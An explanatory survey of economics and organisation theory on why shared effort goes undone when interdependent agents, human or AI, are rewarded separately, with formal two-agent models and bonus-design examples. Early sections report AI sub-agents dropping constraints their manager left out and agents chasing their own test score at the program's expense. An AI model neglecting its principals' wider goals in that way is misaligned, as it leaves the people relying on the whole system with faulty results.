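# Individual evaluation and underprovided shared effort among interdependent agents

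## What happens when interdependent agents are judged separately

People usually split a large job among several workers, and developers now do the same with groups of AI systems. Each member gets a piece of the job and is rewarded for that piece. When the pieces depend on one another, members have little reason to do work that mainly helps the others or maintains something they all rely on, so such work tends to go undone. Economists, organisation theorists and computer scientists have studied this problem, mostly in separate literatures and under different names.

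### A program in four modules

Suppose a company hires four programmers to build an invoicing program. One writes the module that reads in customers' orders, another writes the module that calculates the tax, and the other two handle printing and payments. Each programmer earns a bonus when her module passes its own tests. All four modules pass, but the assembled program charges the wrong tax on some orders. The tax rate changed on 1 April, and the orders module writes 3 April as 03/04, which the tax module reads as 4 March. The programmer who wrote the orders module could have prevented this by spending an afternoon on an unambiguous date format, but that work would not have helped her module pass its tests.

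The company is the principal, the party that sets the agents' tasks and rewards and cares about the group's result. An AI developer, or a user who runs several software agents, can also be the principal. Getting the tax module through its tests is a sub-goal, the part of the group's goal that the principal assigns to one agent and judges that agent on. Whether the assembled program works is a shared state, a condition that no single agent's evaluation covers but that the principal values or several agents' work depends on. Spending the afternoon on the date format would have been shared effort, which is effort spent on the shared state or on helping other agents.

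This can also happen when the programmers are AI agents. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), a manager agent splits a task, such as building a news recommendation system, among sub-agents that each reason about a narrow sub-problem. The sub-agents tend not to apply constraints that the manager leaves out of their sub-tasks.

The programmers' bonus scheme is a case of individual evaluation, in which each agent's reward depends only on its own measured result. Under joint evaluation, an agent's reward rises when the other agents, or the group as a whole, do better. The company could switch to joint evaluation by paying all four programmers a bonus for every month without a wrong invoice. Under relative evaluation, an agent's reward falls when the others do better, as it would with a single prize for the module with the fewest bugs. Raveendran,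 Silvestri and Gulati (2020), in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, reviewed 236 articles and several dozen books and found that researchers often conflate individual and relative evaluation, as though anyone paid for her own results must be competing with her colleagues. She need not be, because under individual evaluation the programmer who writes the orders module earns the same whether the tax module works or fails.

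These terms describe how agents are rewarded, and an agent can care about the group's result even if its evaluation ignores that result. Raveendran and colleagues imagine two workers in Adam Smith's pin factory, one making heads and the other tails. Both may want to produce whole pins, but if the owner pays each of them by the piece, neither worker's pay depends on the other.

Evaluation can also be partly individual and partly shared. *Designing organizations for bottom-up task allocation* (2023) simulates an organisation in which an agent's pay depends on the performance of its own decisions and everyone else's, weighted by a parameter between 0 and 1. Lee and Puranam (2017), in *Incentive Redesign and Collaboration in Organizations*, distinguish the depth of an incentive, the fraction of a person's pay that depends on performance, from its breadth, the number of other people who contribute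 to the performance measure. If the company doubles the bonus for passing one's own tests, it increases depth but not breadth, and the dates do not change.

### Spillovers, complements and substitutes

A spillover is the effect of one agent's effort on another agent's result, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. Clear dates from the orders module help the tax programmer, which is a positive spillover. If the printing programmer speeds up her module by taking most of the computer's memory, the spillover on the others is negative. Spillovers can be one-way, since the tax programmer may have nothing useful to send back.

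Efforts are strategic complements if more effort by one agent raises another's gain from adding effort, and strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain. Let $e_i$ be the effort of agent $i$, $R_i$ its result, and $U_i$ its payoff, which is its reward minus the cost of its effort. The sign of $\partial R_i/\partial e_j$ gives the direction of the spillover from agent $j$ to agent $i$. For agent $i$, the efforts are complements if $\partial^2 U_i/\partial e_i \partial e_j$ is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

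Effort can have a positive spillover without being a strategic complement. Suppose the tax programmer's reward equals her result, which is her own hours plus half the hours her colleague spends on clear dates, $R_i = e_i + \tfrac{1}{2}e_j$. Each hour the colleague spends raises the programmer's reward, so the spillover is positive. But another hour of her own adds one unit however much the colleague works, so their efforts are not complements. If her result is instead the product of their hours, $R_i = e_i e_j$, another hour of hers adds one unit when the colleague works one hour and two units when the colleague works two. The spillover is still positive, and the efforts are now strategic complements.

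Spillovers can also be positive when efforts are substitutes. Suppose two programmers are looking for the same bug, both would benefit from a fix, and each has a 50 per cent chance of finding it alone. The first search raises the chance of finding the bug from zero to 50 per cent, but the second raises it only from 50 to 75, so each has less reason to search if the other does. Spillovers can also be negative when efforts are complements. When colleagues flood a shared test server with jobs, everyone waits longer and has more to gain from submitting jobs early.

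Shared effort goes undone because its benefit goes to other agents, as a positive spillover. If the agents' efforts are complements, one agent's neglect gives the others less reason to contribute, which can compound the loss, whereas if they are substitutes, it may give another agent a reason to step in. Working out the size of this difference requires a formal model.

Authors in this literature use "complementary" in different senses. Some apply it to any efforts that help one another, which is only a positive spillover. Others use it for people with different skills. Raveendran and colleagues cite a 1975 definition under which specialisation alone makes people complementary. In the same review, they come close to the strict sense, in which more of one thing makes another more valuable, when they observe that letting workers pick their own tasks is worth more where the tasks are more transparent.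 Foss and Lindenberg (2011), in *Teams, Team Motivation, and the Theory of the Firm*, move freely between complementary resources, complementary strategies and outcomes that exceed the sum of their parts. When an author calls two agents' efforts complementary, it is worth checking whether one agent's effort changes what the other gains by working harder.

### Three failures that look alike

Someone who sees only the wrong invoices cannot tell why nobody fixed the date format. The failure could have several different causes, which require different solutions.

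Suppose the fix takes 3 units of its author's time and adds 10 to the value of the program. Under the original bonus scheme, she would receive nothing for making it, so she leaves the dates alone. She neglects the shared state because she is evaluated individually, not because she is lazy. She may be working as hard as she can on her own module, which the scheme encourages.

If the company scraps the module bonuses and divides the program's value equally among the four programmers, whoever makes the fix gets a quarter of 10, or 2.5. That is still less than the 3 in effort it requires, so again nobody makes it. This is free-riding, the best-known drawback of joint evaluation, in which people shirk because others share the reward for their effort but not the burden. In a team of three, her share would be 3.33, and she would do the work. Free-riding also weakens effort that individual evaluation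 protects, since a programmer who keeps only a quarter of the value she adds has less reason to polish her own module.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. Suppose all four programmers care only about the finished program and have time to spare. One may still write dates with the day first while another expects the month first, or two of them may each leave the check to the other. Foss and Lindenberg trace the study of such groups to the team theory of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner (1972), who defined a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests.

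The game Hi-Lo shows the problem in its simplest form. Two players each choose "high" or "low" without consulting. Both get 5 if they both choose high, both get 2 if they both choose low, and they get nothing if they differ. Each matching outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its own choice alone, so a pair that has settled on low can stay there although both would prefer high. Foss and Lindenberg note that real players have little difficulty settling on high. Date formats are harder in one respect, because neither format is the obvious "high" and two sensible programmers can easily pick different ones.

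Better pay does not fix coordination failures. In *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014) argue that cooperation requires motivation, coordination requires information, and joint effort breaks down if either cooperation or coordination fails. In *Integration Through Incentives Within Differentiated Organizations*, Kretschmer and Puranam (2008) show through a formal analysis that rewards for collaboration can lower performance if designers ignore the coordination problems that specialisation creates.

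A rough way to tell the cases apart is to give the agents all the relevant information and change nothing else. If the programmers then fix the dates, the problem was coordination. If they know about the fault and still leave it, the next step is to check who would gain from the repair. The sub-agents in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* are hard to classify with this test. When a sub-agent drops a constraint because the manager never passed it on, the cause may be missing information more than a bad incentive.

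### Where the idea comes from

According to Raveendran and colleagues, scholars of organisation design assumed for much of the twentieth century that managers understood the work well enough to contain the problem in advance. Managers would group tightly linked tasks into a single job. If they did this well, only weak links would remain between jobs, leaving little shared work for anyone to neglect. They would rely on job descriptions and reporting lines to align everyone's incentives.

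In a 1972 article, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz defined team production as production that uses several types of resource, belonging to more than one person, and whose product "is not a sum of separable outputs" (quoted in Foss and Lindenberg). When two people lift a heavy crate into a truck, for example, nobody can tell from the result how much each contributed. Computer scientists call the problem of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a group result "credit assignment". Alchian and Demsetz proposed a specialist monitor who disciplines the members and keeps whatever remains after paying them.

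They were worried about free-riding, which is nearly the reverse of the invoicing company's problem. The two problems are connected because a principal who fears free-riding will look for something measurable about each agent, such as results on a set of module tests, and pay for that. This works only for the contributions that the tests or other measures capture.

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave an example from college basketball in his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Coaches praise teamwork, but a player who passes to teammates instead of shooting has poor scoring statistics and is less likely to get a professional contract. A better measure might help, since someone can count the passes that lead to baskets. Better individual measures would help less with programmers whose modules are tested separately, because even a perfect test of each module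 would miss a fault that lies between two modules.

Puranam and colleagues argue that every organisation has to solve four problems. Two concern the division of labour, which means breaking the goal into tasks and allocating them to agents, and two concern the integration of effort, which means providing rewards and information. The invoicing company divides its work competently, but it rewards each agent only for its own module. Puranam and Clement (2020), in *The Organizational Analytics E-Book*, add a fifth problem, which is what to do when exceptions arise. They also defend the "silo", a unit that does not coordinate with its neighbours. They argue that a large company can hardly do without some silos, because certain work needs protection from distraction, and that the skill lies in putting them in the right places. Judging agents separately is therefore not a mistake in itself, and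 the harm it does depends on how much the agents' work affects other modules.

Computer scientists met the same problem when they began to build systems out of many agents. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a survey from 1999, lists the design steps: decompose the global task, set up communication, and coordinate the agents so that they at least do not pursue conflicting strategies. The survey calls the last step "rarely trivial" because agents act selfishly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related concern about a single AI system that creates sub-agents for parts of its own task. A house-building agent may need a subsystem that works only on stairs, but that subsystem should pursue its goal only in the context of building houses. More recently, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, has joined the two literatures. It takes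 an existing catalogue of failures, drawn from 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent AI systems, and sorts them almost perfectly into the universal problems of organising.

Foss and Lindenberg object that much of the economic work, including formal models descended from Alchian and Demsetz, assumes no agent ever acts for the sake of the team's goal. They argue that people often do so once they come to see a situation as "ours", although this motivation is fragile and can give way to self-interest. If they are right, an evaluation scheme that leaves out the shared state need not always lead agents to neglect it.

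### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorist with a formal model can derive exactly how much shared effort goes undone under given assumptions, and which assumptions the result depends on. Laboratory experiments are the most direct way to find out whether people behave like the agents in the model. The experimenter sets the payoffs and assigns people to reward schemes at random, so a difference in helping between the groups comes from the scheme and not from the kind of person who chose it. The drawback is that the experiments are artificial, with participants who are often strangers playing for small sums over an hour or two.

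Firms offer real stakes and long relationships, but managers choose pay schemes for reasons, so a company that adopts team bonuses probably already differed from its rivals. Lee and Puranam avoided this problem by studying a South Korean online retailer that moved its employees from performance pay to fixed salaries in a staggered and effectively random order. They also point out that when a firm introduces group pay and people start helping each other, the cause may be the change in each person's own pay or a reaction to the change in everyone else's, and most reforms change both at once. A natural experiment at a single company can separate these two causes and still leave open whether the same would happen elsewhere.

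In simulations with learning agents, the researcher knows every payoff and can vary one thing at a time, such as how much an agent's reward depends on its own performance. Simulations are therefore a good way to test whether agents that adapt by trial and error, without reasoning about one another, end up behaving as the theory predicts. The result may depend on the learning rule the researcher chose.

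Of the five, teams of language-model agents most resemble the systems that developers now deploy, but their behavior is the hardest to interpret. An experimenter can set an agent's "evaluation" by writing it into the agent's instructions, with no reward attached. An agent told to get its module through the tests may then ignore the rest of the program because it is pursuing that score, or because it takes the instruction as the limit of its job. To separate the effect of evaluation from the effect of narrow instructions, an experiment must change how the agents are judged without changing what they know about the whole task.

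## Theory: how much shared effort individual evaluation leaves undone

A two-agent model is enough to calculate how much shared effort goes undone when a principal judges each agent separately, and how much complementarity adds to the loss. The agents can be the programmers who write the orders and tax modules.

### A model with two agents

Agent $i$ chooses how much effort $x_i$ to put into its own sub-goal and how much shared effort $s_i$ to make. This costs the agent $x_i^2/2 + s_i^2/2$, so each further unit of either kind costs more than the one before. The value of the group's work is

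$$x_1 + x_2 + B, \qquad B = b(s_1 + s_2) + k\,s_1 s_2 .$$

Here $b$ is the direct benefit, the amount a unit of shared effort adds when the other agent makes none, and $k$ measures complementarity. If clear dates from the orders module are worth more once the tax programmer has written code to check them, $k$ is positive. If both programmers are looking for the same bug, $k$ is negative.

We set $b = 0.5$ and restrict $k$ to values between −1 and 1. If $k$ were 1 or more, each increase in shared effort would justify another at least as large, so no best level would exist. If $k$ were below −1, the agents would duplicate so much work that the group would do better if only one of them handled the shared state.

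Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2024), in *Incentive Design with Spillovers*, use the same form for teams of any size. They note that it is a second-order approximation to any smooth production function. Near a given level of effort, it can therefore stand in for most technologies without kinks or jumps.

What would be best for the group? Another unit of $x_1$ adds 1 to the group's value and costs $x_1$, so each agent should raise $x$ to 1. Another unit of $s_1$ adds $b + k s_2$ and costs $s_1$. If both agents contribute the same amount $s$, benefit and cost balance when $s = b + ks$, which gives

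$$s^* = \frac{b}{1-k}.$$

The surplus from shared effort, meaning its value minus its cost, is $2bs + ks^2 - s^2$. At the best level of effort, it equals $b^2/(1-k)$. Work on the two sub-goals adds a surplus of 1.

### No credit for shared effort

Suppose the principal judges each agent on $x$ alone, as the invoicing company does with its module tests. Agent $i$'s payoff is then $x_i - x_i^2/2 - s_i^2/2$. The agent sets $x_i = 1$, which is the best level, and $s_i = 0$, because any shared effort would lower its payoff.

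Since $k$ does not appear in this payoff, complementarity affects only how much the group forgoes, not what the agents do. The group forgoes $b^2/(1-k)$, which is 0.19 at $k = -0.3$, 0.25 at $k = 0$, 0.36 at $k = 0.3$ and 0.63 at $k = 0.6$. As a share of the surplus the group could have had, the loss is 16 per cent at $k = -0.3$ and 38 per cent at $k = 0.6$.

The principal bears the whole loss but would not detect it at any value of $k$ by looking only at sub-goal results. The agents would have no reason to complain, since neither would earn more if the other contributed. For the same reason, letting them talk to each other would not help.

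### Partial credit

Sometimes part of the benefit comes back to the agents. For example, clear dates may help the orders module pass more of its own tests. Suppose each agent's own measured result includes a fraction $t$ of $B$, so that agent $i$ earns $x_i + tB$. This is still individual evaluation, but the same algebra applies when a principal rewards each agent directly with a share of $B$, or when an agent cares somewhat about the group's result, as Foss and Lindenberg argue people often do.

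Agent $i$ now gains $t(b + k s_j)$ from another unit of shared effort, and the unit costs it $s_i$. It therefore chooses $s_i = t(b + k s_j)$. When both agents do this, the only equilibrium is

$$s = \frac{tb}{1-tk}, \qquad \text{which is a fraction} \quad \frac{t(1-k)}{1-tk} \quad \text{of the best level.}$$

The table gives the results for half credit, $t = 0.5$.

| $k$ | Best $s$ | $s$ with half credit | Fraction of best | Surplus lost, no credit | Surplus lost, half credit |
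|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 57% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 0.36 | 29% | 0.63 | 0.32 |

Agents whose efforts are complements do more shared work than the others, 0.36 against 0.25 when $k = 0$. But they fall further short of the best level, because that level rises much faster than their effort does.

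Building up the best level at $k = 0.6$ in rounds shows why. Each agent should contribute 0.5 for the direct benefit alone. The other agent's 0.5 makes it worth adding another $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, which justifies a further 0.18, and so on up to a total of 1.25. Agents with half credit start at 0.25 and respond to each other's effort at half strength, adding 0.075 and then about 0.02. They contribute half the ideal amount in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. The stronger the complementarity, the more of the ideal total comes from the later rounds, where they fall furthest behind.

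With substitutes, agents reduce their effort in the second round. At $k = -0.3$, each agent should take 0.15 off the initial 0.5 because the other is already doing some of the same work. Agents with half credit take off only about 0.04, which brings them closer to the best level. But even as $k$ approaches −1, half credit yields only two thirds of the best level, and for any $k$ the shortfall disappears only when each agent receives full credit, $t = 1$.

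Half credit recovers 81 per cent of the lost surplus at $k = -0.3$ but only 49 per cent at $k = 0.6$. Misjudging spillovers can hurt the principal too. In a numerical example from Dasaratha and colleagues, a principal who ignores large spillovers when setting pay misses most of the available profit.

### All-or-nothing contributions

Some shared work is all or nothing, such as giving two modules a common date convention. Suppose such an item is worth 3 to the group and takes effort worth 1 from each agent who contributes. Without credit, neither agent contributes. With half credit, each agent gains 1.5 if the item exists.

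If both agents must contribute for the item to exist, an agent who contributes gains $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ if its colleague also contributes and loses 1 otherwise. There are therefore two equilibria in which neither agent randomizes. In one, both contribute, for a combined surplus of 1, and in the other, neither does.

An agent unsure of its colleague should contribute only if it thinks the chance that the colleague will contribute is at least two thirds, because $1.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1$. This threshold rises as credit falls, reaching 83 per cent at $t = 0.4$. Below $t = 1/3$, the agent loses by contributing even if the colleague is certain to join in, so "neither" is the only equilibrium.

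A designer cannot count on agents to find the better equilibrium. Farhadi and Chli (2026), in *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities*, study yes-or-no choices of this kind and assume that agents end up in the equilibrium with the fewest contributors. Agents reach it if they all start out doing nothing and each contributes only when it would gain, given what the others are doing. In the date example, neither programmer would ever start. In the two applications Farhadi and Chli computed, vaccination and the adoption of a new technology, the welfare predicted for designs that relied on the best equilibrium was higher than such cautious agents would deliver.

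If one contribution is enough, an agent gains from contributing only if its colleague does not, in which case it gains 0.5. In one type of equilibrium, exactly one agent contributes, and the surplus is 2. The contributor gets 0.5 and its colleague gets 1.5, so each would rather the other did the work. If nothing settles whose job it is, there is also an equilibrium in which each agent contributes with probability one third, and the item is missing four times in nine. A principal can avoid this by naming one agent to do the work.

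### Why some teams get stuck

In *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, Cooper and John (1988) studied how an economy can stay in a slump that everyone in it would prefer to leave. Other economists had built several models in which this happens, based on mechanisms as different as the search for trading partners and increasing returns to scale. Cooper and John showed that these models share two features, spillovers and strategic complementarity, which have different consequences.

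In their game each agent chooses one level of effort. Let $V(e_i, e)$ be an agent's payoff when it chooses $e_i$ and all others choose $e$, and let subscripts 1 and 2 denote derivatives with respect to the agent's own effort and the others' effort. Spillovers are positive if $V_2 > 0$. At an equilibrium no agent gains by changing its own effort, so $V_1 = 0$. If all agents raised their effort slightly together, each payoff would change by $V_1 + V_2$, which equals $V_2$. With positive spillovers everyone would gain, so equilibrium effort is too low. This result does not depend on complementarity. In the table above, for example, agents with half credit provide only half of the best level of effort even when $k = 0$.

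Efforts are strategic complements if $V_{12} > 0$. An agent's best choice then rises with the others' effort, at a rate $\rho = -V_{12}/V_{11}$. Cooper and John prove that a game can have more than one equilibrium in which all agents exert the same effort only if efforts are complements. The rate $\rho$ must also reach at least 1 at some effort level, meaning that an agent there fully matches any increase by the others. With positive spillovers, all agents prefer the equilibria with more effort, but no agent can move the group there alone.

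In the model with partial credit, $\rho$ equals $tk$, which is below 1, so there is a single equilibrium, and its only fault is that effort is too low. In the yes-or-no game where both agents must contribute, an agent's best choice jumps from nothing to a full contribution when its colleague contributes, and this response is steep enough to produce two equilibria. The game where one contribution is enough also has two pure-strategy equilibria, but they differ only in who does the work.

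A more extreme case is a production rule that Cooper and John take from a 1983 paper by John Bryant, in which output per head equals the lowest effort anyone makes. Nobody gains by doing more than the least active colleague, and up to a certain level nobody gains by doing less, so every common level of effort from zero up to that point is an equilibrium. A group can get stuck at zero even when output depends less strictly on the lowest effort. Ray, Baland and Dagnelie (2007), in *Inequality and Inefficiency in Joint Projects*, use a formula that can represent any degree of complementarity. When complementarity is strong enough, their model has one equilibrium in which everybody makes an effort and another in which nobody does.

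Complementarity also produces multipliers. Suppose the principal gets one agent to raise its shared effort by 0.10, before any reaction from its colleague. With half credit and $k = 0.6$, the colleague responds by doing more, which encourages the first agent in turn, and total shared effort rises by 0.143. The ratio of the total change to the initial one is $1/(1-\rho)$, or 1.43 here. At $k = -0.3$ the colleague cuts back, and the total rises by only 0.087. The multiplier also applies to reductions, so when efforts are complements, a principal who distracts one agent from shared work loses some of the other's shared effort as well.

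### Weakest links and best shots

Hirshleifer (1983), *From weakest-link to best-shot*, reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict the table. The paper considers a community whose members contribute voluntarily to something they all use. Economists had usually assumed that the amount available is the sum of the contributions. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution. For example, if every resident of a low island builds the dyke along one stretch of shore, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the amount available is the largest contribution. Hirshleifer shows that, compared with the sum, underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule.

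The weakest-link rule, the most extreme form of complementarity, reduces the shortfall only by lowering the best level of effort; the agents' incentives are the same as when contributions add up. To see this, change the two-agent model so that $B = \beta \min(s_1, s_2)$, where $\beta$ is the value of one unit of the result, and give each agent half credit. Another unit of the result requires another unit of effort from both agents, so the marginal disutility is $2s$ and the best level is $\beta/2$. An agent whose colleague will match it gains $\beta/2$ from another unit, at a marginal disutility of $s$, so it is also willing to go up to $\beta/2$. The best equilibrium therefore has no shortfall. If the contributions add up instead, $B = \beta(s_1 + s_2)$, each agent still stops at $\beta/2$, but the best level is $\beta$.

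Raising $k$ has the opposite effect on the target, because joint effort then creates value on top of what each agent adds alone. The formula that Ray and colleagues use lies between these cases, because it varies complementarity while holding fixed the returns to scaling up everyone's effort. Their equations imply that when $n$ agents split the output equally, equilibrium effort is a fraction $n^{-1/(1-\alpha)}$ of the best level, where $\alpha$ measures those returns. This fraction does not depend on the degree of complementarity. Complementarity therefore makes the shortfall worse when it makes joint effort more valuable than separate effort would have been, but not necessarily when it only means that nobody's contribution is useful without the others'.

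Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies Hirshleifer's three rules to programmers and system administrators whose efforts determine whether a computer system works. With identical agents, the best weakest-link equilibrium is as reliable as it should be, however many agents there are. When agents differ, the one with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the effort level for everyone. Larger weakest-link systems therefore tend to be less reliable, because each added agent may have a lower ratio than the rest. If efforts add up, the agent with the highest ratio does all the work and the others free-ride. Varian's results for the best-shot rule are the same as for the sum, so the extra underprovision that Hirshleifer found under best shot is not universal.

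Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest links also depends on which equilibrium the agents reach. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to a diagram in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, shows the two agents' best responses coinciding along a line that starts at zero, and takes the upper end of the line as the outcome. One argument for the upper end, which Varian works out, is that agents who move in turn will reach it. The first can safely contribute because it knows the second will do best by matching it. In the both-or-neither game, too, an agent that moves first and in full view will contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, reported strong experimental support for the predictions, but their results are weaker evidence about agents who must choose at the same time, because their subjects moved in sequence.

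Brooks objects in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that the dyke story does not fit the weakest-link rule. Suppose two residents each own half of a square island. A resident whose neighbour builds nothing can put a dyke around her own half. This takes a dyke as long as three sides of the island, rather than the two needed for her shore alone, but it protects her whatever the neighbour does.

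Similarly, if a tax programmer can write code that recognises both date formats, her module no longer depends on what the orders programmer does. The neglect then causes her extra work instead of wrong invoices. Before treating a shared state as a weakest link, it is worth asking whether agents can protect themselves separately and how much effort that would take.

### Testing for complements

Agents' shared efforts are complements when the cross-partial derivative $\partial^2 U_i/\partial s_i \partial s_j$ is positive. In the model with partial credit, this derivative equals $tk$.

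For yes-or-no choices, the same test compares an agent's gain from contributing when its colleague contributes with its gain when the colleague does not. If both agents must contribute to the item worth 3, these gains are 0.5 and −1. The difference is +1.5, so the efforts are complements. If one contribution is enough, the gains are −1 and 0.5, and the difference is −1.5, so the efforts are substitutes.

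The test applies to the agent's payoff, so its result can depend on the reward rule and limits on the agents' time as well as on the technology.

**Technology.** The type of activity rarely determines whether efforts are complements or substitutes. In *Multimarket Oligopoly*, Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer apply the test to rival firms by asking whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers the marginal profit of the others. They find that price competition and quantity competition can each produce either complements or substitutes, depending on the shape of demand. When two programmers review the same code, their efforts are substitutes, but if one checks the dates that the orders module sends and the other checks how the tax module reads them, their efforts may well be complements. A principal can therefore change $k$ by dividing the work differently. Sometimes nature fixes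 $k$, as with the weeds that Ray and colleagues describe. A farmer who clears a single plot achieves little because weeds spread back from the neighbours' land.

A good match between people is also easy to mistake for complementarity. In *On Broadway and strip malls*, Bel, Smirnov and Wait (2012) call two workers complementary if they produce more together than separately, and assume that this bonus shrinks as they put in more effort. Colleagues who know each other well, for example, can coordinate with little effort, while strangers have to work at it. In this model, well-matched partners work less hard than strangers and can even produce less in total. The paper reports, from an anonymous industry source, that some airlines stop pilots who know each other from flying together. Complementarity in this sense concerns how much a pair produces and what each member gains from their own effort,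 so it does not determine the sign of the cross-partial derivative. That sign depends on how one member's gain from effort changes when the other works harder.

**Time limits.** So far, an hour of shared effort has not taken an hour away from the sub-goal. Chen, Zenou and Zhou (2017), in *Multiple Activities in Networks*, study agents who each divide their effort between two activities that can be substitutes or complements for each other. A fixed working day makes the two kinds of effort compete. Let $x_i + s_i = 1$, and suppose that a colleague's shared effort also makes an agent's own sub-goal work more productive, so that each unit of $x_i$ yields $1 + g s_j$. With the same costs and partial credit as before, the agent's best choice is

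$$s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,tb + (tk - g)\,s_j\,\right].$$

When $g = 0$, the time limit halves both the agent's shared effort and its response to its colleague. When $g$ is greater than $tk$, the response is negative, so the two programmers' shared efforts are strategic substitutes even though $k$ is positive. Better shared work by the tax programmer lets the orders programmer achieve more in an hour on her own module, so she spends more of her day there.

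**The reward rule.** The credit $t$ multiplies $k$, so an agent that receives no credit does not respond to its colleague's shared effort, even if the technology is highly complementary. In *Equity Pay in Networked Teams*, Dasaratha, Golub and Shah (2023) find the same effect in teams whose members hold shares in a project. A member with a larger share cares more about what it produces with each collaborator, so it reacts more strongly to how hard that collaborator works. A principal who changes the shares therefore changes how strongly the members' efforts affect one another.

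Relative evaluation reduces shared effort. If the principal subtracts a fraction $r$ of the colleague's measured result from each agent's reward, part of the benefit $B$ cancels out because it appears in both results, and the effective credit falls from $t$ to $t(1-r)$. With $t = r = 0.5$ and $k = 0.6$, shared effort drops from 29 to 12 per cent of the best level. At $r = 1$ it drops to zero.

Pay that levels off can reverse the sign of the cross-partial derivative. Cooper and John show that when people produce something together, this derivative is the sum of two effects. The first comes from the technology and is positive if one person's effort makes another's more productive. The second is negative if each extra unit of output is worth less to the person than the last.

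A bonus with a ceiling is a simple example. Let $k = 0.6$, and suppose the principal pays each programmer half of $B$ until $B$ reaches 1, and no more after that. A programmer's first bit of shared effort earns her 0.25 per unit if her colleague does no shared work, and 0.55 if the colleague contributes one unit. If the colleague contributes two units, $B$ has already reached 1, so the programmer's own shared effort earns her nothing.

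## Theory: when joint evaluation helps and what it costs

The invoicing company could try to get its dates fixed by tying each programmer's pay to her colleagues' results. Economists have compared such schemes with individual and relative evaluation for about fifty years, usually by asking which one gets people to work at the lowest cost to their employer. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) fits many of their answers into a single model.

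### The cheapest bonus

Two agents each run a project that either succeeds or fails. Each agent can work, which takes effort, or shirk. The principal wants both to work but sees only the results, and can pay bonuses but not impose fines. Fleckinger and colleagues first consider results that are statistically independent, meaning that once both agents have chosen their efforts, luck on one project is unrelated to luck on the other.

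Suppose two agents each have a project that succeeds with probability 0.3 if neither works. An agent's effort adds 0.3 to the probability that their own project succeeds and 0.2 to the probability that the other's does, and it costs the agent 1. If both agents work, each project succeeds with probability 0.8.

Under individual evaluation, the principal pays an agent a bonus whenever the agent's own project succeeds. Shirking would lower the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.5, so with an effort cost of 1, the smallest bonus that makes the agent work is 1/0.3, or 3.33. The agent then earns the bonus 80 per cent of the time, so its expected pay is 2.67. This is far more than the cost of effort because the principal cannot tell success through effort from success through luck and has to reward both.

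Under joint evaluation, the principal pays only when both projects succeed. If both agents work, the chance of that is 0.64. If one shirks, its own project's chance of success falls to 0.5 and its colleague's to 0.6, so the chance that both succeed drops to 0.30. A bonus of 1/0.34, or 2.94, is now enough, and expected pay falls to 1.88. Joint evaluation costs the principal less because shirking lowers both projects' chances of success, and the shirker's bonus depends on both.

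Relative evaluation cannot get both agents to work here. Suppose an agent earns a prize, of any size, when it succeeds and its colleague fails. An agent that works wins with probability 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. An agent that shirks wins with probability 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20, because shirking raises the colleague's chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.4.

The table repeats the calculation for spillovers of different signs.

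| Effect of one agent's effort on the other's chance of success | Expected pay, individual | Expected pay, joint | Expected pay, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 2.67 | 1.88 | no prize works |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.2 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.20 |

Fleckinger and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that, when agents' results are independent, joint evaluation is cheapest if spillovers are positive and relative evaluation is cheapest if they are negative. Without spillovers, linking the agents' pay gains nothing, so the principal may as well judge each agent alone. The proof uses the rule that the whole bonus should be attached to the outcome whose probability falls by the largest proportion when an agent shirks. In the example with positive spillovers, an agent who shirks would collect the individual bonus 63 per cent as often as one who works, but the joint bonus only 47 per cent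 as often.

The survey's term for positive spillovers is "complements", but the technology in the example has no complementarity in the strict sense. The joint bonus creates some, because working raises the chance of a double success by 0.34 if the colleague works but by only 0.21 if the colleague shirks.

Two features of the model limit what it implies for shared effort. A single kind of effort serves both projects, so agents under individual evaluation still do everything the principal wants, but the principal pays more. They do not do everything the principal wants when shared effort is a separate activity, such as writing clear dates. The saving from joint evaluation also depends on the ban on fines. A principal who could pay 1.67 for each success and collect 1.67 for each failure would get both agents to work for an expected payment of 1, which only covers the cost of their effort, and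 would not need joint evaluation.

Relative evaluation is more useful when the same luck affects both agents. If two salespeople face the same recession, the one who sells more has probably worked harder, whatever the totals. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that comparing agents is valuable only for this kind of information, and that "competition per se is worthless".

### The equilibrium in which nobody works

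At a joint bonus of 2.94, an agent whose colleague shirks gains only 0.21 × 2.94, or 0.62, by working, which is less than the cost of effort. Both agents shirking is therefore also an equilibrium. Fleckinger and colleagues point out that the equilibrium in which both work is fragile, because the lowest bonus that supports it leaves each agent indifferent between working and shirking. An agent with any doubt that its colleague will work does better to shirk.

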